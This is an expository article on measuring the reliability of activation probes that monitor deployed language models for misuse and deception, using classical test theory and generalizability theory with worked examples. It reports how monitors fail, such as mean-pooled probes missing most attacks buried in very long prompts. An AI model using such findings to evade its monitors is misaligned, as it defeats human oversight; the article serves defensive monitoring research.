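# Reliability standards for activation monitors in deployed language models

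## What activation monitors are and what it means for one to be reliable

A large language model processes text in small units called tokens. At each of its layers, it computes a long vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token. An activation monitor is a detector that reads activations while the model runs and raises an alarm when they suggest misuse, deception or another danger. Its main attraction is that it adds little computation, since the model has to compute its activations anyway and the developer adds only a small classifier. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) report in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* that their monitors use about a millionth of the computation that a medium-sized language model needs to do the same job about as well.

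A developer who trains such a classifier makes choices that could reasonably have been different. The seed, the number that fixes the random parts of training, is arbitrary, and within limits so are the training examples and the wording of any prompts used to produce them. The underlying model also changes whenever the company replaces one checkpoint (a saved version of the model's weights) with another. Reliability, in the sense psychologists use for test scores, is the extent to which a measurement would stay the same if conditions like these had been different. The theory needed to study this is decades old, but nobody appears to have published a full reliability study of a deployed monitor's scores, and developers share no standard for how consistent a monitor must be.

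### From activation to alarm

The simplest monitor is a linear probe. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, set out the arithmetic for probes that look for cyberattack requests sent to Google's Gemini models. It goes like this:

1. The developer picks one layer, usually near the middle of the model, and collects the activation x for every token in the prompt.
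2. The probe multiplies each number in x by a learned weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. In symbols, the token's score is w·x + b.
3. A pooling rule combines the token scores into one score for the whole text.
4. A sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), squeezes that score z into the range from 0 to 1. If the result reaches a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm.

Real activations have thousands of entries, but three are enough to show the sum. If a probe has weights w = (0.8, −0.5, 0.3) and a constant b = −0.2, a token with activation x = (1.0, 0.4, 2.0) scores 0.8 − 0.2 + 0.6 − 0.2 = 1.0. If the other three tokens in the message score −2.0, −1.5 and −1.5, the mean of the four scores is −1.0 and the maximum is 1.0. The sigmoid turns these into 0.27 and 0.73, so with a threshold of 0.5 the probe flags the message under max pooling but not under mean pooling.

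That choice can greatly change a monitor's error rates. Kramár and colleagues found that a linear probe with mean pooling missed 99.13% of attacks placed inside very long prompts, presumably because averaging over hundreds of thousands of tokens dilutes the few suspicious ones. When they took a running average along the text and kept its highest value, the miss rate fell to 1.73%, but the probe flagged 75.41% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, compared with 8.20% for mean pooling. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, average scores over a sliding window of neighbouring tokens during training, so that a single very high-scoring token cannot cause an entire exchange to be flagged. McKenzie and colleagues compared six pooling rules and got the best overall results from an "attention" probe, which uses a learned weighted average, though its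 lead over the plain mean was small.

The weights come from labelled examples. For misuse, people or other models label whole exchanges as harmful or harmless, and the developer fits w and b to reproduce the labels. Deception is harder because clear-cut examples are scarce, so researchers often use an instruction pair instead, with one honest prompt and one deceptive prompt. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) feed the model a factual statement as though it were the model's own reply, once after "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world" and once after the same sentence with "deceptive" in place of "honest". They then fit a logistic regression to tell from each token's activation which prompt came before it. They leave out the last five tokens of the statement so that the probe cannot learn whether the stated fact is true. The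 probe learns to tell two prompts apart, and the developer has to test the hypothesis that this carries over to a model deceiving someone of its own accord.

### Detectors that use learned features

A feature-based detector passes each activation through a sparse autoencoder before it reaches the classifier. The autoencoder is a network that converts the activation into a much longer list of feature values, nearly all of them zero for any given token. Ideally, each feature represents something a person can recognise, such as a mention of a pathogen.

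Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) gives the formulas for a detector of personal data in messages to a Japanese company's AI agents. An ordinary probe computes p = clf(h), where h is the activation and clf is any classifier. The feature-based version first computes z = TopK(W·h), where W is the autoencoder's encoding matrix and TopK sets all but the strongest features to zero. It then computes p = clf(z). The vector z has 32,768 entries, eight times as many as h. Training changes only the classifier, not the encoder. Goodfire read the activations of a small model running alongside the main one, so a monitor need not read the model that answers the user.

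Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, used a simpler method. They kept only the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to those. Across 113 datasets, adding such detectors to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent gain. Goodfire, however, reported that on its own task the feature-based detector held up better than plain probes when it moved from synthetic training data to real messages. Goodfire suggests several reasons for the difference, including a bigger shift between training and real data, but has not settled which is right. The autoencoder also makes reliability harder to establish because its random seed and training data are two more sources of variation.

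### Error rates and AUROC

To judge a monitor's alarms, a developer needs cases with known labels and must choose whether the unit being flagged is a message, a conversation or an agent's whole task. The true-positive rate is the share of harmful units the monitor flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless units it flags. The table gives invented scores for nine conversations, as scored by a probe and by a second copy that differs only in its training seed.

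| Conversation | Label | Original probe | Retrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | harmful | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| B | harmful | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| C | harmful | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| D | harmful | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| E | harmless | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| F | harmless | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| G | harmless | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| H | harmless | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| I | harmless | 0.10 | 0.35 |

With a threshold of 0.60, the original probe flags A, B, C and E. Its true-positive rate is three out of four, or 75%, and its false-positive rate is one out of five, or 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes the false alarm on E but also the correct flag on C, so the true-positive rate falls to 50% and the false-positive rate to 0%.

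AUROC does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. Four harmful and five harmless conversations make 20 pairs. In the original probe's column, the harmful conversation scores higher in 16 of them and ties in one (D against G), so the AUROC is 16.5/20, or 0.825.

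Because AUROC averages over every possible threshold, it can flatter a monitor that must run at a very low false-positive rate. McKenzie and colleagues' attention probe had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on their development datasets. At a 1% false-positive rate, their best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases in the test datasets, and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. (Development and test data differ, so the threshold may not explain the whole drop.)

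The retrained probe has the same AUROC as the original, 0.825, and the same true-positive and false-positive rates at a threshold of 0.60, but it flags a different set of conversations (A, B, D and F). For four of the nine conversations, then, whether anyone gets an alarm depends on a random number. A report listing only the AUROC and the two rates would make the probes look interchangeable.

### Observed score, true score and error

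Classical test theory, which grew out of Charles Spearman's work in 1904, offers a way to measure this kind of disagreement. It treats any observed score X as the sum of a true score T and an error E:

X = T + E

The true score is the average a person would get over endlessly many independent repetitions of the test. It need not be true in the everyday sense. If every repetition makes the same mistake about someone, the mistake is part of T. Since the theory takes errors to be unrelated to true scores, the variances add up, and reliability is the share of observed variance that is true variance:

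reliability = var(T) / var(X) = var(T) / (var(T) + var(E))

*Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) applies this model to numbers computed from trained networks. It defines a score's reliability as the share of the differences between cases that would reappear after retraining with a new seed. For a monitor, the cases are usually individual interactions, and T is an interaction's average score over all the probes the developer might equally well have trained.

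No one can observe T, but two repetitions are enough to estimate reliability. If two versions of a test have the same true scores and independent errors of equal variance, their scores share only T, and the correlation between them equals the reliability. The two columns of the table correlate at 0.62. This would mean that 62% of the variance in one probe's scores comes from differences between conversations and 38% from the random seed, but nine conversations are far too few to trust this estimate.

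### What counts as a repetition

Psychologists use several kinds of reliability coefficient, depending on what they repeat. Widaman, Little and colleagues (2011) list split-half, internal-consistency, parallel-form and retest coefficients. Each has a counterpart for probes, though some counterparts are more useful than others.

Retest reliability is the consistency of scores when the same people take the same test twice. For a fixed probe and a stored transcript, retesting provides almost no information, because the same weights applied to the same activations return the same score, apart from rounding differences. Li and Ni had the same problem with language-model benchmarks, where rerunning a prompt gave identical answers, so they varied the instruction wording and the order of the answer options instead. Retesting becomes informative when the model generates a new reply each time. *A validity-guided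 workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) lists random sampling, floating-point differences and silent model updates as reasons a repeated run may differ, and recommends retesting even when the developer has set sampling randomness to zero.

Parallel-form reliability compares two tests that follow the same specification but contain different questions. For a monitor, the natural parallel form is a second probe built by the same method with a new seed, a fresh sample of training examples or a reworded instruction pair. A developer could also reword the user's message and score it again with the same probe. This usefully tests the monitor's sensitivity to phrasing, but a probe that passes could still give different scores after retraining.

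Internal consistency needs only one sitting. It measures how well the parts of a test agree, and the usual coefficient is Cronbach's alpha, which the American psychologist Lee Cronbach published in 1951. For k items,

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

When items rise and fall together, the variance of the total is much larger than the sum of the separate variances, and alpha approaches 1. A probe has no obvious items. Tokens are a poor choice because the seventh token of one conversation does not correspond to the seventh token of another. The probes in an ensemble work better because each one scores every conversation. If the two probes in the table are the items, alpha is 0.77. This is higher than the 0.62 for one probe alone because it describes their combined score.

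Alpha computed from a single scorer is easy to misread, as Zhu (2026) showed in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*. Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against ten-point checklists whose correct marks were known in advance. About 5% of the model's marks were wrong, but the version of alpha for yes/no items was 0.5223 for its marks and 0.5231 for the correct ones. A flawless scorer would have received almost the same coefficient because alpha mostly reflected how the answers varied. In simulations with a fixed error rate, changing only the spread of the answers moved alpha from 0.01 to 0.68.

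Both parts of that result apply to monitors. A developer who splits conversations into segments and computes alpha from one probe's scores cannot tell how much of the result is due to the probe, because there is no other probe to compare it with. Any reliability ratio also depends on the test set. The same probe will appear more reliable on a mix of blatant attacks and recipe requests than on a set of borderline security questions, where the true scores are close together and the same amount of error makes up a larger share of the variance.

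### Why one error term is too coarse

Classical test theory puts everything in an observed score other than the true score, T, into the error term, E, which Brennan's *Generalizability Theory* (1992) describes as "single, undifferentiated". For a monitor, E would combine the effects of the seed, the training data, the instruction pair, the checkpoint and every interaction among them.

Suppose a developer finds a reliability of 0.62 and wants to raise it. If the error comes from seeds, training ten probes and averaging their scores will help. If it comes from the wording of the instruction pair, ten probes with the same pair will all share the same error, and the average will be as far off as before. The coefficient is 0.62 in both cases. There is reason to worry about the second, since Natarajan and colleagues found that the choice of instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variance in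 AUROC between probes. (That is variance in whole probes' performance, which is a different quantity from variance in the scores of single conversations.)

Experiments can also mix sources of variation unintentionally. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), a study of probes during a model's training, one seed set both the split between training and test examples and the probe's starting weights. The spread across three seeds is a fair measure of how much accuracy varies overall, which was its purpose in the study, but it cannot show which of the two caused the variation.

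Changes that move every score at once, a case Li and Ni single out, pose a further difficulty. Suppose a model update lowers each of the original probe's scores in the table by 0.15. The ranking stays the same, the AUROC is still 0.825, and the correlation between old and new scores is 1. But at a threshold of 0.60, only A and B now raise an alarm, where four conversations did before. Classically parallel tests are assumed to have equal means, so the theory does not account for such a shift.

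Cronbach planned alpha as the first of a family of coefficients, with others for consistency over occasions and other conditions. He never wrote those papers, and instead built a general theory with his colleagues. Cronbach, Nageswari Rajaratnam and Goldine Gleser published the first article on generalizability theory in 1963. *Generalizability of Scores Influenced by Multiple Sources of Variance* (Gleser, Cronbach and Rajaratnam, 1965) extended it to measurements that vary in two respects at once, and a book came out in 1972. *Generalizability Theory*, Shavelson and Webb's review of the years that followed, describes it as a theory of the "multifaceted errors" of a measurement. In notes that appeared in 2004, Cronbach doubted that alpha was the best way to judge an instrument's reliability and placed it within this larger system.

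The theory uses methods from the analysis of variance. A facet is a condition of measurement that could have been different, such as the seed or the instruction pair. The investigator varies several facets in one study and estimates the variance components, which are the amounts of score variance due to each facet and to combinations of facets. The universe score replaces the true score and is an interaction's average score over all the conditions across which the developer wants the score to hold. Measurements no longer need equal means, so a shift in every score can count as error if the decision depends on it.

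The investigator decides which conditions belong in that universe. In Brennan's example of a writing test, one researcher may accept only college instructors with doctorates as raters, while another may want high school teachers. Neither is wrong, but a result for one group need not hold for the other. In this framework, a monitor has no single reliability. It may be consistent across seeds but inconsistent across checkpoints, so a developer who reports a coefficient has to say which of these varied.

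### Discrimination, repeatability and validity

People often confuse three properties of a monitor: whether it separates harmful from harmless cases, whether it would give the same answer again, and whether its score reflects the danger it is supposed to detect. *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026) makes the same distinctions for automated marking. It defines reliability as consistency under relevant variation and validity as support for the intended interpretation and use of the scores, and it treats AUROC as one piece of evidence among others.

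A monitor can do well on one count and badly on another. A detector that returned the length of each conversation would be perfectly repeatable but perhaps no better than guessing. The two probes in the table separate the classes equally well but disagree about four conversations. Validity is the hardest to establish, because a monitor can get a good AUROC on a test set by learning something else that happens to differ between the two groups. For instance, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues noticed in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024) that their bioweapons classifier treated instructions about academic formatting as a sign of harmlessness.

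Unreliability limits validity, at least in classical theory. Random error multiplies a score's correlation with any other measure by the square root of the score's reliability, so a monitor with a reliability of 0.62 can correlate at most 0.79 with even a perfect measure of harm. But high reliability does not guarantee validity. If the training examples contain a misleading formatting cue, probes trained with different seeds are all likely to learn it and agree with one another. The mistake then becomes part of the true score, and neither a high reliability coefficient nor an average over many seeds will reveal it.

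## Designing and running a study of where score variance comes from

Generalizability theory divides the work into two steps. In a generalizability (G) study, the investigator estimates the variance components. In a decision (D) study, the investigator uses them to calculate how consistent a proposed monitor would be, such as one that averages five probes. The G study needs careful planning because it can't detect variance from a condition that stays the same throughout, even if that condition might change scores a lot in practice.

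### Choosing the object of measurement

A developer first decides what the scores should tell apart, which is called the object of measurement. If the developer chooses individual interactions, the study tests whether each one would get the same score from a retrained probe, and it needs a score for every interaction from every probe. The developer can instead choose whole monitor configurations, such as particular combinations of layer, training data and pooling rule, and test whether the AUROC would stay the same. That study needs only one AUROC per probe, which summarizes performance across interactions and doesn't show their individual scores.

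Studying AUROC can give a very different answer from studying individual verdicts. The two invented probes in the earlier table had identical AUROCs but flagged different conversations, so a study of AUROC would have found no effect of the seed. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) reports a milder version of this in real probes. Khatri trained 768 probes on three open models, then changed only the batch size and numerical precision used to run the models. Changes in overall accuracy understated the number of changed verdicts by a factor of two to nine, because verdicts flipped in both directions and largely cancelled out.

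Researchers more often report the summary. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), for instance, gives the standard deviation of each probe's AUROC over three seeds, which was below 0.02 for ten of its eleven models. That is a reasonable answer to the question about configurations, but a developer can learn little from it about whether a given user would still be blocked after retraining.

Some studies aim to estimate a single average. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had language models judge whether chatbots' answers were safe, to estimate the overall safety rate. Differences between repeated ratings of the same answer made up a large part of the variance in single ratings but less than 0.5% of the variance of the mean, because averaging over 141 answers and many repetitions nearly removed them. A monitor that blocks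 individual conversations gets no benefit from averaging over other conversations. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, ask evaluators to be similarly clear about which accuracy they are estimating. NIST, the US standards agency where they work, notes that evaluators often average scores without saying whether they mean accuracy on one benchmark or on a wider population of questions.

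The developer must also decide which interactions to include. In *The Dice Roll Method*, Żatuchin (2026) repeatedly asked language models to recommend brands and calculated how reliably the number of brands named distinguished between questions. With five runs per question, the reliability coefficient was 0.96 for 250 different questions but only 0.27 for five versions of one question, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.52. (Żatuchin is affiliated with a company that sells this kind of audit, and withdrew an earlier set of reliability figures that had come from synthetic data.) Similar questions leave few real differences to detect, so a monitor's test interactions should resemble the traffic on which it will make decisions, including the borderline cases.

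From here on, the object of measurement is the individual interaction.

### Listing the conditions that could have been different

Next, the developer lists the facets and decides how to treat each one. A facet is random if the versions in the study represent a larger set, and fixed if the developer wants to make claims only about those versions. Facets A and B are crossed if every version of A occurs with every version of B, and A is nested in B if each version of B has its own versions of A. The table gives a reasonable starting point for a monitor.

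| Facet | How to vary it | Starting choice | What fixing it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | Refit the probe with new random draws | Random, crossed with instruction pairs | Claims about the next retraining |
| Training dataset | Build another set to the same specification | Random if several sets exist, crossed with seeds | Claims about probes trained on other examples |
| Instruction pair | Write other pairs meant to create the same contrast | Random, crossed with interactions | Claims about other acceptable wordings |
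| Wording of the monitored input | Paraphrase the user's message and score it again | Random, nested in interactions | Claims about the same request in other words |
| Layer | Train the probe at another layer | Fixed, crossed with everything else | Claims about other layers, which a developer seldom needs |
| Checkpoint | Run the same interactions through another version of the model | Fixed, crossed with interactions | Claims about future updates |

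"Seed" often refers to several sources of randomness at once. In *The Confidence Manifold*, one number sets the train-test split, the cross-validation folds and the random generation of text. The probe's seed is also different from the underlying model's seed. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (2026) reports results for both, using models trained on the board game Othello and similar tasks. Refitting a linear probe on a fixed model with six to ten seeds changed its score by at most 0.0007, while retraining the models with three seeds gave standard deviations of up to 0.004. Both are small, but only the second includes variation from training the model.

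The starting weights should hardly affect a logistic regression trained until it converges, because the usual penalty on large weights ensures there is only one best solution. The seed matters mainly because it determines which training examples are sampled. A developer who varies the starting weights but keeps the training sample constant could find almost no seed variance and wrongly conclude that retraining is harmless.

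Instruction pairs need a rule about which alternative wordings are acceptable. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a tutorial on using language models as raters, Kishore (2026) warns that paraphrases that change the marking criteria will inflate the error, while near-identical ones will hide it. Kishore recommends using six to ten wordings and having two experts confirm beforehand that they are equivalent. For a deception probe, "pretend you are a dishonest person" probably sets up the same contrast as "pretend you are a deceptive person". "Pretend you are an actor playing a liar" may not, because an actor playing a role isn't deceiving anyone.

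The developer varies the monitored input by changing the text the model reads while keeping the probe fixed. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes this procedure for multiple-choice trivia questions. The researchers fitted their probes once, on activations from a standard prompt, and applied them unchanged to a shorter prompt and a more explicit one. Every question appeared in all three forms, so wording was crossed with questions. Free paraphrases are instead nested within conversations, because the third paraphrase of one conversation doesn't correspond to the third paraphrase of another.

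Khatri's results suggest adding the serving configuration as a facet. When two runs read the same prompt, only 0.076% of verdicts changed. When the models generated text, tiny rounding differences sometimes changed the words they produced, and in those cases 12.9% of verdicts changed. A study of a monitor that reads only the user's prompt can probably omit this facet, but a study of one that reads the model's reply should include it or at least record the configuration.

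Crossing every facet soon becomes unmanageable. Ten instruction pairs, five seeds, five datasets and three layers require 750 probes. Messing recommends a small crossed pilot covering the conditions that vary in deployment, followed by a larger study of the ones that matter.

### What fixing a facet does to the result

Brennan (2003), in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*, gives an invented example in which students write three essays and two raters mark each one. If the essay topics are random, the variance of students' universe scores is 0.25 and the error variance that affects their ranking is 0.09, so the reliability coefficient is 0.74. If the topics are fixed, the same data give variances of 0.30 and 0.04, and the coefficient rises to 0.88. The coefficient changes because some students do better on certain topics, and these differences count as error only if other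 topics could have appeared.

Treating tasks as fixed or random can change which of two measurements looks more reliable. Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, had seven language models mark essays by learners of Chinese. With tasks fixed, the reliability of one model marking one task was 0.540 for stories and 0.651 for emails. With tasks random, it was 0.392 for stories and 0.289 for emails. The email scores look more reliable only when tasks are fixed, because a student's performance varied much more between email tasks than between story tasks.

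Fixing a facet is legitimate when the claim is limited to the conditions that were fixed. A developer who will only train at layer 30 loses nothing by fixing the layer. Messing fixes the choice of judge model because researchers usually pick judges on purpose and do not want to generalize to all possible judges. But a developer who fixes the instruction pair can claim only that the scores are consistent for that wording. At least one facet must be random because, as Brennan points out, if all of them are fixed, every error variance is zero by definition.

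Calling a facet random also implies that the developer sampled its versions rather than choosing them for their differences. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) compares language models pretrained from different seeds, with several fine-tuning runs for each. Pretraining seeds explained 89.9% of the variance in a group of seven that the researchers had selected to span the full range of performance, but 73.6% in a group of 43 sampled at random. A developer who picks the ten most contrasting instruction pairs will likewise overestimate the variance component for pairs.

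### Crossing is cheap for probes

Crossing takes little extra work for most monitors, unlike in a study of human raters, where every rater must mark every essay. The developer runs the interactions through the model once, stores their activations at a given layer, and can then score them with every probe trained at that layer. New instruction pairs require new training activations, but the developer can reuse the stored activations for the test interactions. The developer must run the test interactions again for each new checkpoint or new wording of the input.

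Nesting loses information because some effects can no longer be separated. Huebner and Lucht (2019), in *Generalizability Theory in R*, show which effects these are in the common designs. If each person answers a separate set of questions, the investigator cannot tell a hard question from one that was hard only for that person. Likewise, if each conversation were scored by its own set of probes, the investigator could not tell a generally lenient probe from one that had misjudged a particular conversation.

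The training code determines whether seeds and instruction pairs are crossed. If seed 3 selects the same 500 factual statements for every instruction pair, the two facets are crossed. If the code draws a new sample for each pair, "seed 3" is only a label and seeds are nested in pairs. The analysis then has five components instead of seven, because the seed's own effect merges with the pair-by-seed effect, and the interaction-by-seed effect merges with the residual.

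### The model for interactions, instruction pairs and seeds

Let X be the score that interaction i receives from the probe trained with instruction pair p and seed s. The crossed model splits it into a grand mean and seven effects:

X(i,p,s) = μ + ν(i) + ν(p) + ν(s) + ν(ip) + ν(is) + ν(ps) + ν(ips,e)

Statisticians call the effects with two or more letters interactions, but here they are "combined effects", since "interaction" already means an exchange with the model. Each effect has an average of zero and is uncorrelated with the others, so the variances add up:

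σ²(X) = σ²(i) + σ²(p) + σ²(s) + σ²(ip) + σ²(is) + σ²(ps) + σ²(ips,e)

These are the seven variance components, and each has a concrete meaning:

- σ²(i) is the variance of universe scores, the real differences between interactions.
- σ²(p) is large if some instruction pairs give higher scores to everything.
- σ²(s) is the same for seeds.
- σ²(ip) is large if different pairs disagree about which interactions are more suspicious.
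- σ²(is) is the corresponding disagreement between seeds.
- σ²(ps) is large if a seed raises all the scores with one pair and lowers them with another.
- σ²(ips,e) is what remains. It combines the three-way effect with any other error.

With only one score for each combination, no analysis can separate the three-way effect from error in the last component. But a fixed probe always gives the same stored activations the same score, so nearly all of that component must be the three-way effect. If the model writes a new reply each time, the developer can score several replies per combination to estimate separately how much error comes from variation between replies.

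The variance components describe single scores. A D study predicts the error for designs that nobody has built yet by dividing the error components by the number of pairs or seeds averaged.

### Working out the components from mean squares

The calculation is easiest to follow with one facet. Suppose a developer trains five probes that differ only in their seeds and uses each to score the same 200 interactions. (All the numbers in this example and the next are invented.) The analysis of variance compares three mean squares:

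1. The mean square for interactions is five times the variance of the 200 interaction averages. It comes to 2.65.
2. The mean square for seeds is 200 times the variance of the five seed averages. It comes to 4.15.
3. The residual mean square measures what is left after subtracting both sets of averages. It comes to 0.15.

The averages still contain some residual noise, so the first two mean squares are too large to use directly. An interaction's average over five seeds has variance σ²(i) + σ²(is,e)/5, and multiplying this by five gives 5σ²(i) + σ²(is,e). Similarly, the mean square for seeds should equal 200σ²(s) + σ²(is,e). Solving these equations gives the components:

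- σ²(i) = (2.65 − 0.15)/5 = 0.50
- σ²(s) = (4.15 − 0.15)/200 = 0.02
- σ²(is,e) = 0.15

The mean square for seeds is the largest of the three, but the variance component for seeds is the smallest. Mean squares depend on the size of the study, and with 200 interactions even a small shift between seeds produces a large mean square. The effect of the seed would be highly significant in a statistical test, but it is modest, with a standard deviation of about 0.14, compared with 0.71 for the differences between interactions.

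### The illustrative monitor

The main example uses a different monitor and has two facets, instruction pair and seed. The developer writes ten instruction pairs, trains a probe for every pair with each of five seeds, and uses all 50 probes to score 200 interactions, producing 10,000 scores. The scores are the values before the sigmoid, rescaled so that the total variance is 1.

| Source of variance | Mean square | Variance component |
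|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 26.45 | 0.50 |
| Instruction pair | 103.15 | 0.10 |
| Seed | 22.45 | 0.01 |
| Interaction × pair | 1.15 | 0.20 |
| Interaction × seed | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| Pair × seed | 2.15 | 0.01 |
| Residual | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The arithmetic is the same, with more terms to subtract. For the interaction × pair component, the developer subtracts the residual mean square and divides by the number of seeds: (1.15 − 0.15)/5 = 0.20. For interactions, the developer subtracts the mean squares of both combined effects that involve interactions. This subtracts the residual twice, so the developer adds it back once: (26.45 − 1.15 − 0.45 + 0.15)/50 = 0.50.

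Half of the variance in a single score therefore comes from real differences between interactions. The largest source of error is that which interactions score as suspicious depends on the instruction pair. The choice of pair also shifts scores up or down overall, with a standard deviation of about 0.32. Seeds have little effect of either kind. Natarajan and colleagues' finding that instruction pairs strongly affect AUROC makes this pattern plausible, but it does not give the size of these effects on individual scores.

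If the developer had used only one instruction pair, the monitor would have looked more reliable. The study could not have separated the interaction effect from the interaction × pair effect, so the apparent variance between interactions would have been 0.50 + 0.20 = 0.70. The seed component would have been 0.02 and the residual 0.18. The developer could not have told from these results that more than a quarter of the 0.70 depended on one choice of wording.

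### Fitting the model to real scores

Most researchers now let software estimate the components with a linear mixed model, a regression that treats each set of effects as random draws and estimates their variance. In the R package lme4, the two-facet model is:

```
score ~ 1 + (1|interaction) + (1|pair) + (1|seed)
          + (1|interaction:pair) + (1|interaction:seed)
          + (1|pair:seed)
```

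The formula leaves out the three-way effect because lme4 already estimates it as the residual. The usual estimation method is restricted maximum likelihood (REML), which accounts for the degrees of freedom used to estimate the mean. REML gives the same estimates as the mean-squares method when every combination has a score and no mean-squares estimate is negative. Kishore found that the two methods agreed to three decimal places, and that deleting 3% of the scores at random changed no component by more than 0.001.

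Scores do not always go missing at random. Khatri discarded 96 of 864 planned probes because one model's activations overflowed a 16-bit number format and came out as errors. Mixed models cannot correct for a gap like that, and the developer should report it as a failure of the configuration. *Unbalanced and Missing Data Generalizability Analyses* (Smith and Kline, 2025) explains that several estimation methods exist for uneven designs and none is clearly best. A developer who can run the missing combinations should therefore do so.

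**Negative estimates.** Estimating a variance by subtraction can give a negative number, even though a true variance cannot be negative. If the mean square for seeds in the one-facet example had been 0.12 instead of 4.15, the seed component would have been (0.12 − 0.15)/200 = −0.00015. The usual practice, followed by Brennan and by Song and colleagues, is to replace such values with zero. This is harmless for a tiny value, though it makes the estimates slightly too high on average. A large negative value may mean that the study has too few versions of a facet or that the model omits something important. Smith and Kline reproduce a 1953 example with an estimate of −164 from data on 57 cows spread very unevenly across herds, sires and years. REML software usually returns exactly zero in these cases, so a developer has to look for zeros as well.

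A Bayesian model also keeps variance estimates from going below zero and describes their uncertainty directly. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) used one with weak priors to analyse language models' ratings of school lessons. They checked the results against REML, which ranked the variance components in the same order.

**Bootstrap intervals.** Every variance component needs a confidence interval, and the standard formulas assume balanced data with normally distributed effects. A bootstrap avoids the normality assumption by repeatedly resampling the data with replacement and rerunning the analysis. The 50 scores of one interaction are related, so the developer must resample whole interactions, not individual scores. Żatuchin recommends the same for repeated queries to a language model.

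Resampling only the interactions treats the ten instruction pairs as if they were the only ones possible. To generalize to other pairs, the developer must also resample the pairs and the seeds. Resampling the pairs understates how much they vary, because a resample usually contains duplicates. The variance is about 10% too low with ten pairs and a third too low with three. The developer can correct for this average shortfall, but can't learn from resampling three pairs what scores a fourth would have produced.

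### Skewed scores and mixed traffic

Monitor scores are rarely normally distributed, and after the sigmoid most harmless conversations score close to 0. The variance components depend heavily on whether the developer analyses scores before or after that step. Suppose a new seed adds 1 to every score before the sigmoid. A conversation at −6 then moves from 0.002 to 0.007 on the final scale, while one at 0 moves from 0.50 to 0.73. The change is purely a seed effect before the sigmoid, but afterwards part of it appears as an interaction between seed and conversation, because the size of the shift now differs between conversations.

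The monitor raises the same alarms whether scores are recorded before or after the sigmoid, as long as the developer converts the threshold too. Scores before the sigmoid are usually the better choice because a shift stays the same size across the scale and the scores do not pile up at 0 and 1. Estimating the variance components does not require normally distributed scores, although some of the intervals around them do. If the monitor produces only a yes or no, a generalized linear mixed model can estimate the variance on an underlying continuous scale. Messing tried this on right-or-wrong answers to a multiple-choice benchmark and found that differences between questions within a subject accounted for 71.4% of the variance, compared with 72.2% under the ordinary model. Benchmark answers are much more evenly divided than real alarms, so the two models may not agree as closely when only one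 conversation in a thousand raises an alarm.

Harmful and harmless interactions need separate analyses, because combining them adds the difference between the group averages to the variance between interactions. If a share h of the test set is harmful and the group averages differ by d, the extra variance is h(1 − h)d². Suppose the variance within each group is 0.50 and the averages are 2 apart. An evenly divided test set then has an interaction variance of 0.50 + 1.00 = 1.50, three times the variance within each group, while a test set with only 1% harmful cases has 0.54. A developer could therefore increase the apparent signal by changing the mixture without changing the probes.

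The error may also differ between groups. In Messing's safety data, 94% of the ratings were "safe" and the variance was concentrated in the few borderline cases. The variance between repeated ratings ranged from 0.001 for answers giving specialized advice to 0.033 for those about sex crimes. A monitor's scores could similarly be stable on recipe requests but vary widely on security questions, and a combined analysis would average the two. The illustrative components above therefore apply to one group analysed on its own.

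### Generalizability studies of language-model ratings

In the closest published precedents, language models rate text. These studies are structured like monitor studies, but they vary prompts and models instead of instruction pairs and seeds, and their scores come from generated text rather than activations.

Kishore's tutorial has the most complete worked design. It simulates 7,200 ratings of 120 written requests in which learners of English ask a professor for more time. Three language models rate each request from 0 to 5, using four wordings of the same instructions and five runs of every combination. Requests, wordings and models are crossed, and runs are nested in each combination. Because the ratings are simulated from known variances, they demonstrate the method but are not evidence about any actual model.

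| Source of variance | Component | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | 1.089 | 67.5% | 0.845 to 1.456 |
| Prompt | 0.053 | 3.3% | 0.016 to 0.996 |
| Model | 0.077 | 4.8% | 0.020 to 4.136 |
| Request × prompt | 0.052 | 3.2% | 0.041 to 0.068 |
| Request × model | 0.154 | 9.5% | 0.126 to 0.191 |
| Prompt × model | 0.009 | 0.5% | 0.003 to 0.052 |
| Request × prompt × model | 0.072 | 4.5% | 0.064 to 0.083 |
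| Run and residual | 0.108 | 6.7% | 0.104 to 0.112 |

The usual check, which compares repeated runs of one prompt and one model, would have missed most of the error. When Kishore compared only those five runs, Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement between raters, was between 0.91 and 0.94. The reliability of a single rating fell to 0.74 when the analysis allowed for other prompts and models. The largest source of error was disagreement between models about which requests were better, which repeated runs of one model could not have uncovered. Kishore had also built in a preference for long answers, and the analysis counted part of it as real variance between requests.

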